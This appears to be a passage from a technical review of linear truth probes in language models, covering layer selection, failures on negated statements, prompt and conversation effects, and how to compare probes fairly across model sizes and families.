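In the two-feature calculation, plain statements give R = (a² + b²)/N, where N is the total noise variance, so the ratio can be as high at a layer dominated by association as at one dominated by truth. An equal mixture of plain and negated statements gives R = a²/(b² + N), which favours layers dominated by truth. The ratio also includes variation that a probe can ignore, so it may be small at a layer where a probe works well.

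Marks and Tegmark used causal patching, which copies an activation from a run on one statement into a run on another and records how much the model's verdict changes. A large change means the verdict depends on that activation. But information may remain readable at a token after attention has copied it to later tokens, so patching the original token then has little effect. The activations that best change an output also need not be the easiest to read. Similarly, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found that the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment was not the best one for changing the model's output in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

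The method that takes the least compute is to use a fixed relative depth. The same study chose 0.44 in advance, which meant layer 14 of 32 in a Llama and a Qwen model and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B. A later sweep over ten depths showed that this choice lowered AUROC by at most 0.004, averaged over three concepts. Other work supports only a much wider range. In the study of quantized models, the good layers were between 40% and 90% of depth, or roughly layers 13 to 29 in a 32-layer model. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), which probes for malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, found that layer profiles differed so much across models that it recommends choosing the layer separately for each.

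### When truth becomes readable

All four methods assume that a model has one good layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer and found that the good layers depend on what the model has to work out. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b on nine sets of 1,000 to 2,000 statements, with each set half true and half false. False sums were off by at most 10, so a rough estimate would not expose them. They used logistic probes on the final token. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

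| Task | Example (shortened) | When a probe can read it |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Boston is in the United States | Near perfect by layer 8 |
| F1 | Boston is not in Australia | Near perfect, early to middle layers |
| F2 | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Near perfect, early to middle layers |
| F3 | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Near perfect, early to middle layers |
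| F4 | Exactly 2 of these five cities are in Germany | Late, AUROC about 0.8 |
| F5 | Of these six cities, exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece | Late, with no stable direction |
| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 | Much later than F0, after an abrupt rise |
| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Much later than F0, after an abrupt rise |
| A3 | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Late and gradual |

The variance ratio also peaked at different layers for different tasks. A researcher who picks the layer using city statements may therefore probe a layer that is too early for arithmetic, and wrongly conclude that the model has no linear representation of whether a sum is right.

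These scores come from probes tested on the task they were trained on, so they don't show how badly a probe can fail on a different task. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on plain city statements at each layer, then applied it without retraining to negated ones. In layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0. The layer 8 probe, for example, was nearly perfect on plain statements but almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds well.

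### Why negated statements invert

The two directions described in *Truth is universal* account for such an inversion. With y as in the two-feature calculation, let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then approximately

x = μ + y·t_G + y·p·t_P,

where μ is the average activation for the topic, t_G is the general truth direction and t_P is the one that depends on polarity, that is, on negation. True and false plain statements differ along t_G + t_P, while true and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. For city statements, y·p equals c, which is +1 when the city and country match and −1 when they do not, so this is the two-feature model again, with t_G as a·u and t_P as b·v.

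*Truth is universal* reports this two-dimensional subspace in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. A classifier built on it classified simple statements as true or false with 94% accuracy. Finding the subspace in several model families suggested that it is a stable feature of how language models represent truth.

Poulis and colleagues argue that the subspace is a temporary stage in the computation. They measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 and the general direction about 0.09. At layer 12, which the earlier study had analysed, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one, whose share was falling.

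If these shares are proportional to b² and a², we can put them into the two-feature calculation. The gap on negated statements, as a fraction of the gap on plain ones, is

(a² − b²) / (a² + b²).

At layer 7 this fraction is (0.09 − 0.38)/(0.09 + 0.38), or −0.62. The classes are in the wrong order but still far apart, so the AUROC will be near 0 if there is little noise. At layer 12 the fraction is zero, so a mass-mean probe trained on plain statements would be at chance on negated ones. At layer 16 it is positive. The calculation therefore places the change of sign just after the last inverted layers that Poulis and colleagues observed. The match is rough because their probes were logistic and the two directions together explain only 47% of the variance at layer 7 and 66% at layer 12.

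To judge "Boston is not in Australia", a model must work out whether the city and country match and whether the sentence is negated, and then combine the two. A linear probe can't do the combining. Suppose it scores a statement as α·c + β·p + k, where c is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and p is 1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. True statements (plain matches and negated mismatches) score α + β + k and −α − β + k. False ones score −α + β + k and α − β + k. Both pairs average k, so no choice of α and β puts all true statements above all false ones. A linear probe can therefore read truth across both kinds of sentence only after the model has computed the product of c and p.

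This is one explanation for why probes differ between models. If two models complete the combination at different depths, a probe at the same layer, or at the same relative depth, can work on one and invert on the other. Poulis and colleagues calculated the variance shares only for Llama-3.1-8B, so the shares do not show that the four models in which the two-dimensional subspace was found were all probed before the combination was complete. Depth also cannot explain every failure on negated sentences. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests on LLaMA 30b, CCS detected negation instead of truth even at the last layer, and model size is a rival explanation.

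Training on plain and negated statements together is still a valid remedy despite the criticism, but it gives a weaker signal wherever the general direction is still small.

### Smaller Llama and Gemma models

Poulis and colleagues found the same limit on difficulty in the other three models. Probes transferred well among the three simplest factual tasks, F0 to F2, but poorly to the counting tasks, F3 to F5, regardless of model size, model family or prompt instructions.

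The effect of those instructions depended on the model family. In the Llama models, asking whether a statement was correct helped probes trained on arithmetic transfer to the simple factual tasks. In the Gemma models, it mainly helped probes trained on the counting tasks transfer to those factual tasks. A prompt that improves transfer between two tasks in one family may therefore do little for the same two tasks in another.

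### Which token to read

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared the usual choice, the final token, with max pooling, which takes the largest value across tokens. The final token separated the classes better for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models.

In a chat, the last token could be the answer's final word, its full stop, or the special marker that closes the turn. Von Klinski and colleagues kept the token rule of each probe they tested, and the rules varied widely. For example, one probe averages over the whole answer except its last five tokens, while another reads the model's "Yes" or "No" to a follow-up question. The team also trained two probes on identical city and translation statements. One used bare sentences and read their last token. The other used the sentences as the assistant's replies in a chat and read the marker that closes the turn.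 On answers written by Llama 3.3 70B, the bare-sentence probe had an AUROC of 0.628 and the chat probe had 0.899. A probe trained on bare sentences can therefore perform poorly on a chat model even when the model's activations contain a usable signal. Because both the format and the token changed, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

The closing marker is identical in every example, so the probe can't pick up the meaning of the last word. But the marker depends on each model's chat format, so a researcher comparing model families should match positions by their role in the text, such as "the marker after the answer", and check that the tokeniser has not split the marker into several tokens.

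To test whether the last token's identity matters, Poulis and colleagues replaced the colon at the end of a prompt with a full stop and kept the rest fixed. The probe directions hardly changed, especially in later layers. They seem to depend more on what the model is about to do at that token than on the punctuation mark itself.

### Asking the model to judge

The usual prompt for a truth probe is the bare statement. Poulis and colleagues compared it with a version that opens with "Is the following correct?" and closes with "Answer:". Asking the model to judge correctness did not make correctness easier to read within each task. The simplest factual tasks were almost perfectly readable under both prompts. With the question added, arithmetic with one or two operations became readable more gradually and peaked only in the final layers, while probes for three operations did worse throughout.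 The two-city task also became readable later, and scores on the longer lists fell.

A probe trained on bare statements pointed in a very different direction from one trained on the same statements with a question added, but probes trained with differently worded questions closely resembled one another. When Poulis and colleagues applied bare-statement probes to the question version without refitting, scores on arithmetic fell sharply at the layers where the bare-statement signal first appears, and fell less in later layers. Scores on plain and negated city statements fell at only a few layers.

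The question also made the directions for different tasks more alike. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on arithmetic barely transferred to city statements until the question was added, when they transferred almost perfectly. This is possibly because the model must prepare the same kind of answer for both tasks, so the probe may be detecting the answer the model is about to give. Such a probe would be useful for predicting the model's answers but less useful for detecting when they are wrong.

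Poulis and colleagues ran several controls and found that the prompt's effect depended on both the question and the "Answer" cue. Without the cue, the question produced directions close to those from bare statements. When they kept the cue but replaced the question with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright", or with a request to read the sentence, the directions changed less than they did with the question, and transfer did not improve.

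### More steps, weaker signals

Even at the best layer, the signal weakens as a statement requires more intermediate results. A probe trained on the two-city task reached an AUROC of almost 1 on that task, but only about 0.6 on lists of five cities. Training directly on lists of five raised this to about 0.8. Similarly, a probe trained on arithmetic with two operations scored about 0.65 on three.

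To find where the signal was lost, Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list. The signal dropped at three cities and fell very little further at four and five. With two cities, the model can treat "exactly 2" as two separate facts and check that both hold, but with three it has to count. The number of facts alone therefore doesn't explain the loss.

At layer 25, the probe's direction accounted for 29.3% of the variance in activations for statements that join two facts, but only 3.3% for the two-city task and 1.1% for lists of five cities. A low percentage does not necessarily mean the probe will fail, because the figure was only 1.0% for single arithmetic operations, which the probe could still separate at that layer.

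The probe may fail on longer lists because the model counts correctly but stores whether the statement is true in a form that no weighted sum can extract, or because the model fails to count correctly at all. Poulis and colleagues left the link between probe performance and the models' own accuracy to future work, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right. This matters when comparing models, because one that counts reliably could have a readable signal on lists of five where Llama-3.1-8B has only a weak one. Researchers should check how often the model judges the same statements correctly before blaming the probe.

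### Text that comes earlier

In practice, a statement usually follows other text. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured how much an earlier sentence changes a probe's score. In one example, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight, the premise is that New York lies in the northern hemisphere, and the probe scores the answer "June". A relevant premise should change the score, but an unrelated sentence or a premise scrambled into random characters should not. The paper divided the size of the shift from an irrelevant premise by the size of the shift from the real one, so 0 is ideal and 1 means that both shifted the score by the same amount.

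On Llama-2-7B, a logistic probe trained without premises was 93% accurate at its best layer. Its average probability rose from 0.50 to 0.78 when a premise supported the answer and fell to 0.24 when a premise contradicted it. But its error score was 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated premises. Training on examples that included premises reduced these scores to 0.52 and 0.58, and the resulting probe was 96% accurate. The error scores for Llama-2-13B were not consistently lower.

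The most accurate layer was often not the most stable one, so choosing a layer by accuracy alone can produce a less stable probe. On a dataset of picture descriptions, logistic probes trained with premises were 94% accurate at layer 21 and 93% at layer 12, but their error for unrelated premises was 0.72 at layer 21 and 0.61 at layer 12.

Part of this sensitivity comes from the model's own inference. When Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations of a premise along the truth direction in Llama-2-13B, the scores of statements that followed from it moved the same way, by up to about ten percentage points. The later layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo-7B also depended more than those of the base version on whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect.

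In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how much adding a relevant passage changes the truth direction at each layer of four instruction-tuned models. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for a false completion from the activation for a true one, with and without the passage, and measured the angle between the two resulting directions. The directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle, near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B but between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. The angle never reached zero, and when the passage contradicted what the model had learned, it grew again in the later layers of every model except SmolLM3. Using Llama's layer number for Qwen would therefore select a layer where added text still changes the direction a great deal.

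A conversation can reverse a probe's scores at every usable layer. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false yes-or-no answers, using activations at the "Yes" or "No" token. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers, the probe's scores reversed and the model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

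The probe may have learned only which answer was expected. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, still labeled according to the facts, and obtained a direction that worked in both settings. They then replayed a conversation in which the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The new probe still ranked answers to general questions correctly, but on questions about chakras it ranked false answers above true ones. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions was 95%.

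A different layer would not have helped. Probes could reliably read truth from around layers 24 to 26 onward, and the reversal appeared at nearly all of those layers. Lampinen and colleagues also used the test conversations to choose the layer, which should have favoured the probe.

The reversal seems to depend on the role the model plays. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the scores partway back. These shifts were somewhat weaker in Gemma 3 12B and small in the 4B model, perhaps because the 4B model makes less use of a long conversation. The scores also reversed in Qwen3 14B on opposite day. That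 model could not be tested on the questions about consciousness, because it answered only 52.2% of them correctly even without a conversation.

### A layer sweep for an unfamiliar model

1. Write down the prompt format, the chat markers and the token at which the probe will read in use, and collect activations in exactly that form. A single run gives the vectors for all layers and tokens, so save two or three candidate tokens at once.

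2. Prepare separate validation sets of plain statements, negated statements, statements that follow irrelevant text, and statements at the end of a long conversation on the same subject. Add arithmetic or counting if the probe will meet them, and record the model's own accuracy on every set. Put a further test set aside.

3. Fit a probe on plain statements at every layer, or at the same number of evenly spaced layers in each model under comparison. Plot AUROC against relative depth as well as layer number.

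4. Apply each probe, frozen, to the negated statements, and mark the layers where its AUROC falls below 0.5. Then refit at each layer on an equal mixture of plain and negated statements, and score the two kinds separately. If the refitted probe works where the frozen one inverted, the general direction is present and the mixture is the better training set. If both fail, move to a later layer.

5. For each layer, take the lowest AUROC across the validation sets, and choose a layer in the middle of the widest stretch where this minimum is high. Suppose layer 8 scores 1.00 on plain statements, 0.05 on negated ones and 0.70 after irrelevant text, and layer 18 scores 0.98, 0.96 and 0.88. Plain statements alone favour layer 8, but its minimum is 0.05, against 0.88 for layer 18.

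6. Repeat the sweep with an explicit question about correctness if the probe might meet one in use. Refit for that prompt unless the frozen probe keeps its score, and compare the probe with the model's own verdict, since the question may turn it into a predictor of that verdict.

7. Score the chosen layer once on the untouched test set. If no layer passes on the long conversations, restrict the probe to short ones or retrain it with examples from later turns, and test it again on conversations about new subjects.

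## Comparing probes across model sizes and families

Researchers often find that truth probes work better on larger models. The reason is hard to identify because models of different sizes usually also differ in depth, training text and the layer probed.

Marks and Tegmark made an early comparison within one family, using the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2. They took sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and a matching set with "smaller", and plotted the models' activations along the two directions in which the activations varied most. In the 7B model, the sentences grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false sentences separated in both sets but in opposite directions, so a probe trained on "larger" sentences would probably reverse the labels on "smaller" ones. In the 70B model, true and false sentences separated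 along the same direction in both sets.

Probes trained on the two sets together were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations in both the 13B and the 70B model, with every fitting method tested. The fitting method mattered more in the 7B model, where mass-mean probes did worse than logistic probes and CCS.

### Testing negation across eight Llama models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* whether failures on negated sentences depend more on the model or on the probe. They used statements on six topics: animal classes, city locations, chemical symbols, scientific facts, the home countries of inventors, and Spanish translations. For each topic, they trained probes on plain statements and tested them on the negated versions, so the tests introduced no new facts.

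The four probes were a logistic probe, a mass-mean probe, a linear support vector machine (which separates the classes by the widest gap) and a small neural network. All four were applied to the final token, at the layer where the variance between true and false statements was largest relative to the variance within each class. A topic counted as a success if the AUROC on negated statements was above 0.5. The table numbers layers from 0 and includes a Mistral model that was tested separately.

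| Model | Layer read | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its Chat version | 12 and 13 of 32 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its Chat version | 13 of 40 | 4 of 6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 13 of 32 | 4 of 6, with scientific facts borderline |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version | 12 and 13 of 32 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33 of 80 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 33 of 80 | 6 of 6 |

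The four kinds of probe gave nearly the same results from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. Bao and colleagues concluded that the models, not the probes, caused the failures Levinstein and Herrmann had reported, and that consistent truth directions emerge only in capable models.

To check whether a probe could find a separating direction in any set of high-dimensional vectors, one control experiment replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and fitted the same probes to statements about animals. On held-out statements, the AUROC was 0.50 for the logistic probe and the support vector machine, 0.52 for the neural network and 0.58 for the mass-mean probe. With the trained weights, all four scored 1.0. The information the probes use must therefore come from pretraining. But it need not be information about truth, because random weights also remove any association between words such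 as "salmon" and "fish".

The 0.5 threshold makes the counts hard to interpret. In the two-feature calculation with noise of variance 1, changing the truth strength a from 1 to 1.1 and the association strength b from 1.1 to 1 raises the AUROC on negated statements from 0.42, which counts as a failure, to 0.58, which counts as a success. A small change in the relative strength of the two features can therefore look like the sudden appearance of a truth direction.

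Sampling error adds to the problem. Marks and Tegmark's set of negated Spanish translations has 354 statements, and on a test of that size a probe with no signal has a standard error of about 0.03. If the six topics were independent, such a probe would pass at least four about a third of the time.

The zero for Llama-2-7B is more informative. If the topics were independent, random scores would fail all six only one time in 64. The topics aren't fully independent, because they share a model and a sentence pattern, but the probes probably had some signal and ranked negated statements in the wrong order on several topics.

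The results also don't isolate the effect of size. Among base models, Llama-2-7B passed no topics, while Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each passed four. Moving from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B raised the count as much as moving to Llama-2-13B. LLaMA 30b, a first-generation model more than twice the size of Llama-2-13B, failed most of Levinstein and Herrmann's negation tests.

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on plain and negated statements together and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". Scores again rose with the model's general capability. Llama-3.1-8B passed on every topic, but scored lower on "or" than on "and" for animals, chemical symbols and translations.

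### Predicting a right answer from the question

Comparisons of answer correctness are harder to interpret because each model's labels depend on its own answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations at the last token of a question predict that the model will answer correctly. They trained mass-mean probes on TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and applied them without refitting to other datasets, including Cities (which country a city is in), Medals (which country won an Olympic event) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

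They also built a baseline that didn't use the model's activations, a logistic regression that predicted each model's success from a separate OpenAI model's numerical summary of the question. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | TriviaQA, text baseline | TriviaQA, probe | Cities, probe | Medals, probe | GSM8K, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.534 |
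| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.759 | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.807 | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.790 | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 0.846 | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct 2410 | 0.789 | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.578 |

The probe for the 70B model scored highest on TriviaQA and Medals, but scores did not rise steadily with model size. On Cities, the 70B model's probe tied with Mistral 7B's. On questions about the birth years of notable people, it scored 0.708, lower than the probes for four of the five smaller models. The 32B model's probe scored below Llama 3.1 8B's on TriviaQA and Medals.

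The comparison with the text baseline gives better evidence that the 70B model is different. On TriviaQA, the probe beat the logistic regression baseline by 0.067 for the 70B model but lost to it by 0.048 to 0.055 for the others. A stronger decision-tree baseline beat the probe on every model, by only 0.027 for the 70B model but by 0.089 to 0.112 for the rest. The 70B model's errors were harder to predict from the text with logistic regression than the other models' errors, yet the probe predicted them better.

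However, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested only one model of that size, which they acknowledge as a limitation. That model was also an instruction-tuned Llama 3.3, while the 8B Llama was a base model from version 3.1. The difference between the two could therefore come from size, version, post-training or something specific to the 70B model.

The choice of layer also affects the ranking. Each model's layer was chosen on TriviaQA, which meant layer 76 of 80 for the 70B model. At that layer, the 70B model had the lowest GSM8K score of the six models, 0.499. At layer 32 it reached 0.625, which would rank fourth if every model used its best layer for GSM8K. Moving from layer 76 to layer 32 also raised its AUROC on simple arithmetic from 0.835 to 0.979. It still led on Medals when each model used its best layer for that dataset, with 0.794 against 0.712 for the next model. The best-layer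 scores are slightly inflated because the layers were chosen using the test data.

### Similar scores across three families

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* compared Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all instruction-tuned, with weights compressed to 4 bits. On TruthfulQA, linear probes had AUROCs of 0.914, 0.904 and 0.915 respectively. On FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia, the AUROCs were 0.955, 0.960 and 0.921. On HaluEval, which gives the model an evidence passage followed by a correct or fabricated answer, all three were at least 0.997.

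These results don't show that the three families represent truth equally well. The study tested each probe only on held-out items from its training dataset, and models with equal in-domain scores can differ completely in how well their probes transfer to other datasets. The study also used at most 400 items per dataset and tested on a fifth of them. With 80 test items, an AUROC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the apparent gap on FEVER may be noise.

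The HaluEval scores may also reflect an easy dataset. Without a trained probe, a measure of how widely the first layer spreads its attention separated correct from fabricated answers with AUROCs of 0.866 to 0.941. The two kinds of answer probably differ in ways that take little processing to detect.

The best layer differed by family. On the three natural-language datasets, linear probes peaked at layers 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral, but at layers 19 and 20 of 28 in Qwen. Comparing the families at half depth would have meant probing Qwen before its peak. The study had no full-precision baseline, so it can't show whether compression affects some families more than others.

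### Difficulty is easier to read in some families

A correctness probe can score well by detecting how difficult a problem is, so it could score higher on one model than another only because the first encodes difficulty more clearly. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict the difficulty of 500 problems per dataset. The difficulty ratings were the same for every model and came from human performance for AMC (competition mathematics) and Codeforces (programming), and from the performance of other language models for GSM8K.

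The table shows Spearman's rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty for instruction-tuned models from two families. A value of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0 means no relation. These values aren't comparable with AUROCs.

| Model | AMC | Codeforces | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.860 | 0.734 | 0.533 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.864 | 0.757 | 0.549 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.811 | 0.580 |
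| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.841 | 0.612 | 0.532 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.847 | 0.629 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.880 | 0.698 | 0.527 |

On Codeforces, family mattered more than size. The 3B Llama model scored higher than the 72B Qwen model. But the base versions of the largest Llama and Qwen models scored almost the same (0.649 and 0.646). Much of the difference between families therefore seems to appear only after post-training.

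Lugoloobi and Russell fitted the effect of size with the formula

1 − ρ = C · N^(−α),

where ρ is the rank correlation, N is the number of parameters, and C and α are constants. The exponent α was 0.045 for AMC, 0.066 for Codeforces and 0.020 for GSM8K. A model with ten times as many parameters would therefore have a gap to perfect performance that is about 10% smaller on AMC, 14% on Codeforces and 4% on GSM8K. On AMC, for instance, a correlation of 0.850 would rise to 0.865. Size explained 40% of the variation in the logarithm of this gap on AMC but only 12% on GSM8K.

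The size effect for human-rated difficulty is real but small. It could slightly raise the scores of correctness probes on larger models, but not enough to explain results like the 70B model's lead on Medals.

### Missing facts

If a model doesn't know that Krasnodar is in Russia, no probe can recover that fact from its activations. Missing knowledge could explain low scores on obscure statements, but it doesn't explain well why probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, because Azaria and Mitchell's classifier worked well on that model and Bao and colleagues took part of their data from the same source.

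An inverted probe is evidence that the model has the facts. To consistently rank "Paris is not in France" above "Paris is not in Japan", the probe must use activations that distinguish the matching pair from the mismatched one. If the model lacked the facts, the probe would score near 0.5. Bao and colleagues ranked the models by general benchmarks, not by their accuracy on the tested statements, so the models may still lack some facts in particular topics, such as the home countries of inventors.

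### Facts without a shared truth direction

A model can also encode facts without representing truth in the same direction for different kinds of statement. Bao and colleagues measured how far true and false statements separated at each layer of Llama-2-7B, using plain, negated and joined statements together. Only Spanish translations showed a clear peak in separation. One would expect this if the truth feature were weak compared with association and other sources of variation.

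But the negation test is not enough to support their conclusion that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction. All four kinds of probe were trained on plain statements, so they could all have learned association instead of truth, even if the model had a separate truth direction.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why a truth direction might appear in training after the model has learned the facts. It starts from the observation that false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, 2.1% of labelled events were marked as certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one false statement can therefore predict the following text better.

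They trained small one-layer transformers on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. If there are many possible attributes, knowing whether the first pair is true reduces the average cost of predicting the last token by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

This is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 but only 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99, so a model trained on mostly true text gains little from tracking truth.

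With ρ at 0.99, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear probe could classify the first pair as true or false only after about 7,500. Raising ρ to 0.999 delayed this truth direction further, and it never appeared when all the training sequences were true. Model families trained on text with different proportions of falsehoods might therefore develop truth directions at different rates, although the experiment didn't test this on real families.

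An analysis of a simplified version of the model shows how the direction can arise. The subject's token adds a vector for the expected attribute, and the attribute's token subtracts a vector for the attribute that appeared. If the two match, they largely cancel, so the total vector is shorter. A linear probe can't measure length directly, but the model then rescales every vector to a standard length. Suppose one component always has size 1, and the whole vector has length 1.4 for a true pair and 2 for a false one. After rescaling, that component is 0.71 for the true pair and 0.50 for the false one, a difference a linear probe can detect.

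Ravfogel and colleagues then examined Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers released snapshots from its training. Their probe predicted whether the statements before the final one were true.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.648 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

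Probes on models of the same architecture and size can therefore range from useless to fairly good, depending on how long the model has trained. That may help explain the difference between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, since Meta trained the newer model on several times as much text. But in Pythia, factual recall and the probe's performance improved together, without the clear delay seen in the small models. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign that rescaling produced the truth direction in Pythia, where the signal built up gradually over many layers. The Pythia results are only weak evidence that a large model can learn facts long before it develops a truth direction.

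### Whether the layer explains the ranking

Truth directions change with depth, so the choice of layer could explain some of the differences that Bao and colleagues found. They probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the general and polarity-dependent truth directions equally strong. In that case, the two-feature calculation predicts AUROCs near 0.5, slightly above for some topics and slightly below for others, which fits the count of four out of six.

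Llama-2-13B was probably at a similar stage. Marks and Tegmark plotted its activations for plain and negated statements about cities. The directions separating true from false statements in the two sets were opposite in early layers, perpendicular at layer 12, and the same in later layers. Bao and colleagues used activations from layer 13, so AUROCs near 0.5 would be expected there as well.

Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-70B at 41% of its depth and Llama-2-13B at 33%. The larger model may have passed more topics partly because the chosen layer was further through its processing. A later layer would probably have raised the number of topics passed for both models.

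Layer choice is a less convincing explanation for Llama-2-7B. It was probed at the same layer as Llama-3.1-8B, and for five of the six topics it had no later layer with clear separation. It could still have a usable layer that the variance ratio misses. Marks and Tegmark chose layers by causal patching instead and still found better transfer in larger models, so the size trend is unlikely to come entirely from choosing layers by variance ratio.

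Bao and colleagues did not repeat the negation test at other layers. Poulis and colleagues' sweep of Llama-3.1-8B and Marks and Tegmark's plots of Llama-2-13B are partial checks, and both suggest that the chosen layers were too early. Neither covers Llama-2-7B or Llama-3.1-70B, so it is still unclear whether layer choice alone could produce the whole ranking.

### Too little data and very large activations

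Having too few training examples usually moves a probe's AUROC towards 0.5, so it doesn't readily explain an AUROC that is consistently below 0.5. It can still distort comparisons between models of different sizes, because larger models have longer activation vectors. Suppose the class averages are 4 units apart, the noise has variance 1 in every direction, and a mass-mean probe is trained on 80 examples of each class. Its expected AUROC is about 0.85 with 4,096 coordinates and 0.78 with 8,192, although unlimited data would give 0.998 in both cases. Noise in real activations is concentrated in fewer directions, so a shortage of examples should reduce AUROC less.

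Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they varied the number of training questions. Larger models needed fewer examples, even though their vectors are longer, so their correctness signal seems stronger relative to the noise that affects the probe. Across the models, 160 questions were enough for a reasonably good probe, and training on 2,560 gave results that matched those from the full 48,540. Simple arithmetic needed the most training data of the test sets.

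Activation scale is another possible cause of differences between families. Multiplying all activations by the same number doesn't change a mass-mean probe's ranking, but one coordinate with very large values can ruin the ranking. Suppose one useful coordinate has class averages 2 units apart and a standard deviation of 1, while a second coordinate carries no information and has a standard deviation of 50. With 200 examples per class, the class averages of the second coordinate typically differ by about 5 by chance. The probe gives this coordinate more weight than the useful one, and its AUROC on new data falls to about 0.51. If the researcher first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, the AUROC is 0.92.

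Neither Bao and colleagues nor Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues varied scaling in their comparisons, so scaling could explain the differences in mass-mean scores. It is less likely to explain Bao and colleagues' negation results, because four different fitting methods largely agreed. Bao and colleagues also loaded only the 70B models with 8-bit weights, so numerical precision varied with model size. Lower precision is more likely to hurt a probe than help it, so it probably doesn't explain the 70B models' better results.

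### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Choose at least three sizes from each of two families, with similar sizes in both. Compare base models with base models and instruction-tuned models with instruction-tuned ones, and use the same numerical precision throughout. Where possible, include more than one model at the largest size.

2. Test whether each model knows the facts. Ask for each fact in several wordings and keep those that the model answers correctly every time. Run the main comparison on facts that all the models know, then repeat it on each model's own set, because the shared set will contain mostly easy facts.

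3. Give every probe the same statements and the same split into training, validation and test data. Keep all versions of a fact in the same part of the split. Train with 160, 640 and 2,560 examples to see whether a weaker model would catch up with more data.

4. Run the full layer sweep on every model, and report the score at a fixed relative depth as well as at the chosen layer. If the ranking of the models changes between the two, the layer is part of the explanation.

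5. Compare a probe trained on plain statements with one trained on an equal mixture of plain and negated ones. If the mixed probe fails at every layer on facts that the model knows, a shared linear direction is probably missing or very weak.

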